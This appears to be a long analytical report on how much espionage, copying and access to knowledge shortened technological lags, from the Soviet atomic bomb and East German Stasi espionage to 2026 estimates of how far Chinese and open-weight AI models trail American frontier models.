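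Uranium was a bigger problem for the Soviet project. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, reports that an American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known supply. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders didn't know where they would get their uranium. A Soviet team had found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first reactor. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

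The Soviet Union started its first reactor in December 1946, four years after the United States, and its first bomb also came four years after the American one. Getting from a reactor to a bomb took the Americans 31 months and the Soviets 32, even though Soviet physicists had a stolen description of the finished bomb before they had a reactor. The theft may still have saved time, because without it a country devastated by war would probably have taken longer than the Americans.

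Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb project are between one and three years. In *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a 1950 newspaper report, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission says that Fuchs saved the Soviet Union one to two years. In 1951, a committee of Congress estimated that all the known spies together had saved it 18 months or more. The Federation of American Scientists later cited estimates of about two years. Holloway wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, which implies that they saved it two or three years.

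These are informed judgements rather than calculations, but some evidence supports them. In September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design, which was lighter than the copy and about twice as powerful. Its designers had learned from making the copy and might have needed longer without that experience.

The errors in American forecasts don't measure how much time the Soviet Union saved by spying, because the forecasters failed to allow for either the spying or how much Stalin would sacrifice to get a bomb. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted that another country could build a bomb in about five years, or by 1951. In 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

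The spies' reports were useful because the Soviet Union had physicists who could understand them. In 1941 two of them had used a published paper by Peierls to calculate that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that analysts at the RAND Corporation considered Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 as advanced as any country's. Peierls thought Soviet physics was weaker than that, but he admired what the physicists achieved.

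Soviet physicists later designed a hydrogen bomb largely on their own. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for one, but these were misleading. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States. The lag was shorter than for the atomic bomb, which they had copied, probably because they now had uranium, reactors and experienced staff.

### Knowledge that weapons designers did not write down

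In 1943 some physicists expected that designing a bomb would be easy once they had the plutonium or enriched uranium. According to The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought its task was too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use such recollections in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* to argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. If every designer retired without training a successor, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be uninvented, because anyone who wanted to build one from the surviving documents would have to reinvent part of the technology.

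Something similar later happened with a material code-named Fogbank, which the United States had used in its own warheads. By the time it needed more, few records remained and almost all the experts had left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

But a shortage of tacit knowledge only delays a determined government. According to Gordin, no country has built its first bomb faster than the Americans did, but several have succeeded. Tacit knowledge is also not enough by itself. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it still took almost six years to get from the decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to the first test in October 1952. It first had to build reactors and a plutonium plant, with far fewer resources than Stalin gave Kurchatov.

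### A bomber and a missile

A captured machine contains details that its drawings may leave out. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet government kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. Tupolev's team took one bomber apart and recorded about 105,000 parts. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947.

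Tupolev could see from the parts what to make, but his suppliers often couldn't make it. American sheet metal came in fractions of an inch and Soviet in millimetres. A slightly thicker sheet added weight and a thinner one was weaker, so engineers had to choose a new thickness for one part after another. They used a Soviet engine, whose designer had learned his trade by building American engines under licence.

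Tupolev took 23 months from Stalin's order to the first flight of the Tu-4, a copy of Boeing's B-29. Boeing had taken about 25 months from the US Army's order for B-29 prototypes, though it had begun design work earlier. Seven months after the Tu-4 flew, Boeing flew the B-47, a jet bomber that made both aircraft seem outdated. Building the Tu-4 still gave the Soviet Union more than 800 bombers and gave its factories experience with new materials and electronics.

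Soviet engineers gained much more time from a simpler weapon. In September 1958 a Taiwanese pilot fired an American Sidewinder missile, which steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine, at a Chinese fighter. The missile hit but did not explode, and China later passed a captured missile to the Soviet Union. A Soviet engineer later compared it to a university course. The Soviet copy, the K-13, was ready by about 1960, while the Americans had spent roughly ten years developing the original, much of it on finding a cheap and reliable way to steer it.

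### Computers that arrived as the frontier moved on

In the 1960s the Soviet Union designed its own computers. The BESM-6, in production from 1968, performed about a million operations a second, a speed IBM's Stretch had reached in 1961. But Soviet factories made many incompatible models, which had little software. At the end of the decade, the Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs.

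IBM published manuals describing how its machines responded to instructions, and the copiers obtained machines and software without its permission. The software was especially valuable. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of the main operating system, estimated that it took about 5,000 person-years to build. A copy that responded to instructions exactly as IBM's machines did could run the same programs. But the copiers still had to make their own chips and disk drives, which were often slow or unreliable.

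| Western original | First delivered | Soviet copy | In production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 | 1965 | ES-1020 | 1972 | 7 years |
| Intel 8086 processor | 1978 | K1810VM86 | About 1985 | 7 years |
| DEC VAX-11/780 | 1977 | SM-1700 | About 1987 | 10 years |

IBM announced the successor to System/360 in 1970, before the first Soviet copy was in production. If computers double in performance every two years, the leader's newest machine is about 11 times better than the copier's when the lag is seven years, and 32 times better when it is ten. In these examples, copying didn't shorten the lag of about seven years that the BESM-6 already had.

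Critics have blamed the decision to copy IBM for the decline of Soviet computer design. But any Soviet design would have depended on the same poor chip factories, so better designs might not have closed the gap. The Diplomat notes that Soviet industrial espionage often led to technical dead ends, although a study of East German spying found larger benefits.

### Stolen memory-chip technology

In October 2020 the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC pleaded guilty in a US court to receiving a trade secret stolen from Micron, a US maker of memory chips, and paid a $60 million fine. UMC had hired staff from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, including engineers who brought confidential files with them. It was developing a memory-chip manufacturing process for Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese company with state backing and no memory technology of its own.

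The files could help UMC's engineers choose materials and dimensions, but Jinhua also needed American equipment for its factory. In October 2018 the US government restricted exports to the company. UMC stopped work on the project, and Jinhua had to abandon its plans for mass production. The case doesn't show how well the copied process would have worked, because the restrictions stopped the project first. A judge acquitted Jinhua itself in 2024, finding that prosecutors had not proved their case.

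### Chinese fighter aircraft

Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. Yet its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service only in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, and with weaker engines. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become much harder to copy because they have become more complex.

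Combat aircraft went from having hundreds of components in the 1930s to about 300,000 in the 2010s. These parts can interfere with one another, so engineers discover many problems only by building and testing the whole aircraft. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35, and any one of them could reveal only a small part of what the team knew. A stealth aircraft also requires unusually precise manufacturing, because three screws protruding by less than an eighth of an inch can make it visible to radar. Car factories switched to building military aircraft in the world wars, but car or airliner factories can't easily switch to building stealth aircraft.

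For comparison, Gilli and Gilli use the Dreadnought, a British battleship that made all others obsolete in 1906. Germany matched it within three to five years, although its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design and had little experience building advanced warships. German companies could use what they already knew about steel, chemicals and machinery.

China had trouble even with older aircraft that it had bought or copied under licence. At one point, Chinese engines for the J-11, a copy of a Russian fighter, reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for those in the Russian aircraft. China spent about $22 billion developing engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, and the engine intended for the J-20 still wasn't ready in 2018.

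Gilli and Gilli also argue that copying saved little money. They cite prices of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and put the saving at 14% to 20%, but those prices imply 16% to 30%. Neither range isolates the effect of theft, since Chinese wages were lower and the two aircraft differ.

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that complexity isn't the only barrier. Export controls and patent law also limit what China can get, and governments sign treaties against the spread of some weapons because technical difficulty alone doesn't stop it. The article adds that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which countries legally acquire weapons and learn from them. Gilli and Gilli's reply, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), stresses how little error a modern aircraft can tolerate. Even a 0.1%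 chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

Others think copying has helped China more. An article in China-US Focus argues that imitation lets China produce new weapons faster and more cheaply, though it warns that a backward country can fail to use this advantage. An expert told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2014 that China's weapons had improved because of better manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it stolen. This suggests that foreign technology became more useful as Chinese factories improved.

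China also narrowed the gap in fighter aircraft with the J-20, even though, as Gilli and Gilli point out, the plane took about 20 years to develop, much like the F-22. In the late 1990s China had experience of building only Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, so it began at least 30 years behind and ended perhaps 12 to 20 years behind. Legal purchases and Russian training account for some of the gain. Gilli and Gilli's evidence ends in 2018. China has since fitted Chinese engines to the J-20 and built more J-20s than the 187 F-22s that the United States put into service.

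### When theft saves the most time

Theft should save the most time when the main obstacle is the design, and the least when it is production skill. The table compares how long some of the copies took with how long the originals took.

| Technology | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Water-powered spinning | About 3 years | 11 months |
| Atomic bomb | 3.5 years | 4 years |
| B-29 bomber | About 25 months | 23 months |
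| Sidewinder missile | About 10 years | About 2 years |
| IBM System/360 | About 3.5 years | 4 to 5 years |
| F-22 fighter | About 20 years | About 20 years, for a weaker aircraft |

In Mansfield's study of commercial products, imitators took on average about 70% as long as the innovator. Only two of these six copiers were clearly faster than that. The Sidewinder fits the claim well, because the design was ingenious and a small missile was fairly easy to manufacture. Slater was fast because he brought the production skill with him, which suggests that stealing an expert can help when a stolen design doesn't.

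The other four copiers spent most of their time on materials, factories and testing. That also fits the claim, but the comparison is rough because a copier usually starts with weaker industry than the innovator had. A copy that took as long as the original may still have saved years. The reasoning may also be circular if historians infer from a copy's slowness that production was the main obstacle.

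Submarine propellers provide a better test, because the Soviet Union obtained the information and the production equipment separately. An American spy ring led by John Walker helped it learn how the US Navy made quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg illegally sold the Soviet Union suitable machines and controls. Soviet submarines then became quieter, but they had already begun to improve, so the machines don't account for all of the change.

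Stolen software, by contrast, can be used without building a factory. IBM's programs ran on Soviet computers once the hardware was compatible, and a stolen AI model would likewise run on any suitable chips.

### Thefts missing from the record

Historians can study only the thefts they know about. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Oscar Seborer's spying at Los Alamos stayed hidden from the public for 70 years. Theft looks less useful than it is because a successful thief has good reason to stay silent, and the victim may think that a rival made the discovery independently.

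Failed thefts are missing too, because a spy agency has little reason to publicise documents that nobody could use, and cases usually become famous because the copy worked. This makes theft look more useful than it is. It isn't clear which bias is larger. Prosecutors and companies may also exaggerate what they lost, while the engineers who made a copy may play down how much help they had.

The value of theft is harder to isolate when followers could also learn from legal sources. The US government published an official account of the atomic project in August 1945, and *Notes on Dark Sun* points out that the United States also gave the Soviet Union a great deal openly through its wartime aid programme. The table's estimates of a follower's lag before the theft are approximate and depend on which earlier achievement is used for comparison.

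| Case | Lag before the theft | What the copier obtained | When the copy worked | Estimated time saved | What the copier still had to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | 18 years in 1789 | Slater's skill and memory | December 1790 | No firm figure | Working machines, then an industry |
| Atomic bomb | At least 2.5 years in mid-1945 | Bomb design and plutonium data | August 1949 | 1 to 3 years | Uranium mines, reactors and a plutonium plant |
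| B-29 bomber | Almost 3 years in mid-1945 | Three aircraft | May 1947 | No firm figure | Materials, electronics and engines |
| Sidewinder missile | About 2 years in 1958 | A captured missile | About 1960 | No firm figure, probably several years | A production line |
| IBM System/360 | About 7 years in 1968 | Machines, manuals and software | 1972 | No figure in years; much of 5,000 person-years of programming | Chips and disk drives |
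| Micron memory chips | Jinhua had no technology of its own | Confidential files and experienced staff | Not before work stopped in 2018 | No firm figure | A factory with foreign equipment |
| Stealth fighter | At least 30 years in the late 1990s | Design data and a crashed aircraft | 2017, with weaker engines | Little, according to Gilli and Gilli | Engines, software and precise manufacturing |

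## Statistical estimates of what stolen, shared and withheld knowledge is worth

Case histories mostly record thefts that proved useful. A statistical estimate can average over the useless documents too, but only if there is a record of everything the spies delivered. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, kept such a record, which survived the upheaval of 1989 by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses it to estimate how much spying in the West helped East German industry between 1970 and 1989.

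### The Stasi's list

Glitz and Meyersson's June 2017 draft describes a list of 189,725 technical reports from 2,968 Stasi informants, many of them mid-ranking engineers in Western firms. Stasi evaluators recorded the date, the source and a few keywords for each report. Half the informants delivered four reports or fewer, while the most productive one, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344.

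Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and matched as many as they could to 16 industrial sectors. They could then assign 151,627 reports to at least one sector, and two thirds of those reports dealt with computers and electronics.

Firms could request specific technology. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics maker that had moved into electronics, asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered a memory chip in June 1988 and the technology for making it in September, almost two years after the request.

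### Separating spying from everything else

For each sector, Glitz and Meyersson measured the gap as the natural logarithm of West German TFP divided by East German TFP. They then asked whether the gap shrank more in the three years after a heavy flow of reports. Their equation is, in simplified form,

change in gap over 3 years = c × patents − b × reports − θ × gap + sector effect + period effect

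"Reports" is the number received over the previous three years per million euros of the sector's output. "Patents" is West Germany's patent applications per million euros of output minus East Germany's, a stand-in for ordinary research. The sector effect accounts for each sector's usual rate of catching up or falling behind, and the period effect accounts for changes common to all sectors. The estimate of b therefore comes from comparing each sector with itself in other years.

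Two things could still distort the estimate. When West German firms made many discoveries, there was more to steal, but the gap between the two countries also widened, which would make spying look less useful than it was. The East German government may also have targeted its spying at industries it already expected to improve, which would make spying look more useful than it was.

To deal with this, Glitz and Meyersson looked for an instrumental variable, something that changed how many reports an industry received but had no other effect on its productivity. In one version they used only reports from informants who were already active at the start of the period, since the Stasi could not have placed them in response to later events. In another they used informants who stopped reporting. When a productive informant in the chemical industry stops, fewer chemical secrets arrive, for reasons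 that may have nothing to do with East German chemistry.

Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the ordinary regression. Neither is perfect, because the Stasi could ask old informants for new kinds of information, and Glitz and Meyersson could not find out why informants stopped reporting. But Glitz and Meyersson checked whether the reports predicted changes in the gap between West Germany and other rich countries, which had no access to the stolen information. The reports did not, so the main result probably isn't just a side effect of ups and downs in West German productivity.

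### How much the spying helped

In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson found that one standard deviation more information cut the log TFP gap between West and East Germany by 7.3 percentage points. For example, a West-to-East productivity ratio of 2 would fall to 1.86. One standard deviation is almost as large as the average flow of reports.

Without any spying, the ratio of East to West German total factor productivity would have been an estimated 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the gain from spying at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

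Earlier versions gave different figures. The June 2017 draft had 6.9 points instead of 7.3. It also said that without spying, the average gap of 189% would have been only 6.3 percentage points larger, which implies an East-to-West ratio 2% lower. In August of that year, Meyersson and Glitz (2017) said the gap would have been 9.5% larger. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, cited a 2017 version for the claim that East German productivity would have been 10.3% lower.

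The June draft's coefficients, b = 0.049 and θ = 0.589, allow a rough check. The value of θ implies that if a burst of stolen information pushes an industry's gap below its usual level, 59% of the improvement disappears over the next three years. Holding the gap down therefore takes a steady flow of information, whose long-run effect is b × reports/θ. At the average flow of 1.52 reports per million euros, the effect is 0.126, which means the East-to-West ratio would have been about 12% lower without spying. This is much closer to the published 13.3% than to 2%.

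The 13.3% estimate is still less precise than it sounds. It is based on only 16 sectors, and in the June draft b rose by more than half when Glitz and Meyersson weighted the sectors by output instead of employment.

A relatively small number of high-quality reports produced most of the benefit. The effect was larger in sectors closer to the West German frontier, as Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity would predict. This difference between sectors is some support for the logistic rule, under which a distant follower learns slowly, over Nelson and Phelps's rule.

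Spying also tended to crowd out ordinary research. The equation holds patenting fixed, so b leaves out any discoveries that East German firms failed to make because they were waiting for stolen ones. The historian Kristie Macrakis had argued that the Stasi's technical espionage failed for similar reasons, and also because high-tech research needs an openness that spies can't allow. Glitz and Meyersson agree that it damaged research but consider the programme a success overall.

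A follow-up study, the Barcelona School of Economics' *The Economic and Political Effects of Espionage*, examines 142 individual combines, the large state-owned groups that ran East German industry, in the late 1980s. When the rate at which a combine received stolen information rose by 10 percentage points, its output and productivity were each 1.0% higher over the next five years, and its exports 0.8% higher. The combines also invested more, but did not hire more workers or better-trained ones.

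### Why East Germany stayed far behind

By the June draft's figures, West German TFP was 2.9 times East Germany's in 1989. Applied to that ratio, the published estimate implies that West German TFP would have been about 3.3 times as high without spying. After twenty years of very successful espionage, East German TFP was therefore about 35% of the West German level, when it would otherwise have been about 30%.

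Electronics received by far the most reports but remained one of the weakest sectors. West German productivity in electronics was about 5 times East Germany's in 1989, and the June draft estimates that it would have been 6 to 7 times as high without the spying.

One reason is that the Western embargo stopped goods much more effectively than information. Relative to output, West Germany imported about eight times as much as East Germany. An East German engineer might have had the full description of a Western process but not the machines, chemicals or components it required. He or she would have had to get substitutes from other East German factories with the same problem. Zeiss had samples of its one-megabit chip in 1988 but never mass-produced it.

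Central planning also gave managers little incentive to use information well, because firms that fell behind did not lose customers to better ones. West German TFP was also growing, by an average of 2.5% every three years across the 16 sectors, compared with 4.6% for East German TFP. At those rates, the average gap would have taken about 150 years to close.

### What theft costs the victim

Glitz and Meyersson found no effect of East German spying on West German productivity. East German firms hardly competed with West German ones, so the victims lost few sales.

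American firms seem to have suffered much more. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American firms between 1995 and 2024. China benefited in 80% of them. The targeted firms' revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years, and the effects lasted up to a decade.

They found no such fall after failed thefts, such as one in which the FBI arrested an employee of the paint maker Valspar before he could hand over the files he had copied. This makes it less likely that spies were choosing firms about to decline. But firms that stop thieves may also be better run, and thefts that do great harm are probably more likely to reach court. An average loss of 40% is therefore probably too high for thefts in general.

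If victims cut their research, theft slows the leader as well as helping the follower, as copying can in the step-by-step model. But the follower may gain much less than the leader loses. American exports in the targeted industries fell by 40% over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that China's share of the world market grew as a result. They are less sure of these industry figures than of their figures for firms, because Chinese exports were rising even in industries where the thefts had failed.

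The victims did little to close themselves off. They went on hiring Chinese graduates, patenting with foreign inventors and selling in China.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

In 1914 the First World War divided the scientific world into an Allied camp, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of their former enemies that officially ended in 1926.

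Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how long journals took to reach Harvard, using the stamps its librarians put on them on arrival. A leading German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication before the First World War, about 500 days after in 1917, and still about 100 days after in the early 1920s. Large international congresses also became rare, with 443 between 1900 and 1914 but only seven from 1915 to 1918. Organisers excluded Germans from all such congresses in 1919 and still from about half in 1925.

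The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in the same way, so most scientists were probably unaware of the newer work rather than refusing to cite it.

To find out how this affected scientists' own research, Iaria and colleagues compared those whose fields had relied on the best work from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with those whose fields had relied on the best work from home, such as American biologists. The results imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the other camp's research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

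The war disrupted science in many other ways, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues controlled for changes that affected a whole field within one camp, and when they excluded chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons.

Most of the harm came from losing access to a small share of the papers. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers from the other camp lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. The most productive scientists lost the most, which fits the East German finding that a few good reports mattered more than the rest. The study can't separate the effect of late journals from that of lost conversations. The conversations may have mattered more than a 100-day delay in the post, given how much Collins's laser builders learned from visits.

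### Permission to use what is already public

After the same war, the United States licensed American firms to use German-owned patents it had seized. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) used nearly 130,000 chemical inventions to compare fields with and without such licences, and found that licensing raised American invention by 20%. According to an earlier draft of the paper, most of the increase came from firms that learned by making the licensed products. Iaria and colleagues describe the effect as an increase in American patenting in the 1930s, more than a decade after the licences began.

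Losing control of their patents does not seem to have discouraged the Germans from inventing. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, found 28% more German invention in the affected fields. Perhaps German firms worked harder once they had competitors, as firms with equal technology do in the step-by-step model.

In 1956 Bell, the American telephone monopoly, settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares how much later innovation built on Bell's patents and on other firms' similar patents. Their 2017 draft estimates that the settlement increased innovation building on Bell's patents by 17%, mainly from young and small companies. The increase was lasting but occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell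 still dominated that market, so newcomers selling telephone equipment had few potential customers.

Anyone could read these patents before the licensing began, so the 20% and 17% figures measure the value of permission to use an invention and the experience gained from using it. They provide little evidence of what a follower gains from learning a secret. A follower beyond the reach of the leader's courts may already be using the leader's patents without permission, and would then gain nothing from a licence.

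### Secrecy imposed on inventors at home

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, and lifted almost all the orders at the end of the war. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) found that the orders kept the technology out of public view, but reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it and made it harder for firms to turn the secret inventions into products.

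Most of the secrecy orders ended together, so a patent application from 1940 could stay secret for about five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports that secret inventions from 1945 received 15% more citations from later patents than those from 1940. Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because wartime research changed quickly and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

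Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that firms moved their patenting away from the affected kinds of technology until at least 1960, some 15 years after the secrecy orders had ended.

### Weighing access against secrecy

These studies measure different things (productivity, papers, patents and citations), so their results cannot be ranked directly. The gap equation gives a rough idea of how such effects would change a lead. In the earlier example, the leader advances by 10 units a year, the follower's own research adds 4, the diffusion rate is 0.3 and the lag is 2 years. If access to the leader's patents raised the follower's own research by 20%, as in American chemistry, the lag would shrink by about three months. This estimate assumes that every field gains equally and that 20% more patents means 20% more progress, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

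If secrecy slowed the leader by 13%, the leader would have to cut the diffusion rate by a tenth, from 0.30 to 0.27, just to keep its 2-year lead. Halving the rate would lengthen the lead to 3.6 years, compared with 4 years if secrecy did not slow the leader. A 13% slowdown is larger than Gross's evidence suggests, because his figure applies only to inventions that build on the hidden ones.

Secrecy therefore gives the leader a net benefit, at least in lead time, if it keeps knowledge from rivals. It does more harm than good if rivals learn the secrets anyway, through spies or their own research, while the leader's other laboratories do not. A boycott can be even worse, because the side that imposes it also loses access to the other side's work, as American biochemists did.

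### From productivity to months

One might convert the East German estimate into time saved, like the one to three years that historians give for the Soviet bomb. The time saved by a 15% gain in productivity would be however long the industry would otherwise have taken to improve by that much.

| Pace of improvement | Time that a 15% gain is worth |
|---|---|
| 0.8% a year, as for West German TFP | 17 years |
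| 1.5% a year, as for East German TFP | 9 years |
| 5% a year | 3 years |
| Doubling every two years | 5 months |

None of these figures measures how much sooner spying led East Germany to make a product. TFP covers everything a sector made, including goods that no informant reported on. A firm could also copy a chip five years sooner and show almost no gain in TFP if most of its chips were faulty.

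The equation's θ plays the same part as the diffusion rate, but no one could have used it to predict when East Germany would catch up, even if West German technology had stood still. A gap that closes by 59% in three years closes at a rate of about 0.3 a year. If missing knowledge were the whole problem, a follower with that diffusion rate and no research of its own would settle only 3% behind a leader whose TFP grew by 0.8% a year. Errors in measuring TFP can make θ look too large, but even a rate of 0.05 would leave the follower only about 15% behind. East Germany was 65% behind, so most of its gap must have had causes that information could not remove.

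## How far AI followers trail the frontier

East Germany's lack of knowledge was hard to separate from its poor factories and missing parts. AI models are easier to compare because anyone with access can test the leader's and the follower's models on the same tasks. Even so, 2026 estimates of how far Chinese and open-weight models trail the best American ones range from about one to eight months.

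### From test scores to months

A single test doesn't stay useful for long, because old models fail almost every task in it and new ones solve almost all of them. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each test has a difficulty, D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, s, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with capability C should then score

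1/(1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

If s is 0.2, raising a model's capability from 140 to 150 lifts its score from 88% to 98% on a test of difficulty 130, and from 12% to 50% on a test of difficulty 150. Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores, so the models don't all need to have taken the same tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

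To measure China's lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on each day and finds the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within 1 point as equal. In mid-December 2025 the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had raised the American record to 146.8 on 16 April, so the lag was 8 months. From 2023 to early 2026 the daily lags averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so a single measurement depends heavily on its date.

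For open-weight models, Epoch AI used a more generous rule. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat an earlier record-holder in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was 4 months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, compared with 3 months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025. The 4-month lag would have been 6 months if Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher score.

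Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the lag estimates of 7 months and of 3 or 4 months largely cover the same followers. The estimates differ partly because of their rules for a tie. Some of the best early open-weight models were also American, such as Meta's Llama 2.

In early 2026, open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of 8 points, with a margin of error from 7 to 11. Epoch compares this gap with the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The open-weight models were four, six or eight months behind, depending on how one converts points into time.

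### Other estimates

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. In July it published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute has estimated the lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In July scaling01 estimated the lag of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and in November Tom's Hardware cited estimates by Mozilla and Epoch.

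| Source | Follower | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Nine tests in five fields, two of them not public | 8 months |
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's data | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Tests in four fields, one of them not public | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | Open-weight models | By mid-2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
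| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Epoch's index, from early results | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models | September 2026 | Not given | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3, against Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | Not given | 6 to 7 months |

Tom's Hardware also suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, but that is a guess about the future and not a measurement.

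### Why the estimates differ

A follower can be level with the leader in one field and far behind in another, so the measured lag depends on which tests are used. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96% or 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 96% to 100%. On PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 79%.

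Kimi K3's results were even more uneven. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind them at cyberattacks. Given 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

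Developers can also tune their models to public tests, and they choose which results to publish. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, including 12 on image understanding and none on cyber tasks. DeepSeek's published results showed V4 Pro to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI estimated a lag of eight months. Part of that difference comes from the fields CAISI chose rather than from tuning. But the two models' results on PortBench, which no developer could have trained on, suggest that tuning matters. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of two American models released in April and May, yet on PortBench GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than an American model released in February.

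CAISI belongs to a government that wants to be ahead, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda. However, CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results. It also gave GLM-5.2 a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and the model scored 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI's estimate of a 6-month lag for GLM-5.2 matches Epoch's estimate for open-weight models under the stricter rule.

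A model's measured lag depends partly on how an index combines its tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives each test in its index a fixed weight. By scaling01's count, 58% of the weight went to short programming problems and to tasks in which a model acts on its own over several steps. Kimi K3 was strong at both. Epoch's index also covers difficult mathematics, where Kimi K3 still trailed a seven-month-old American model.

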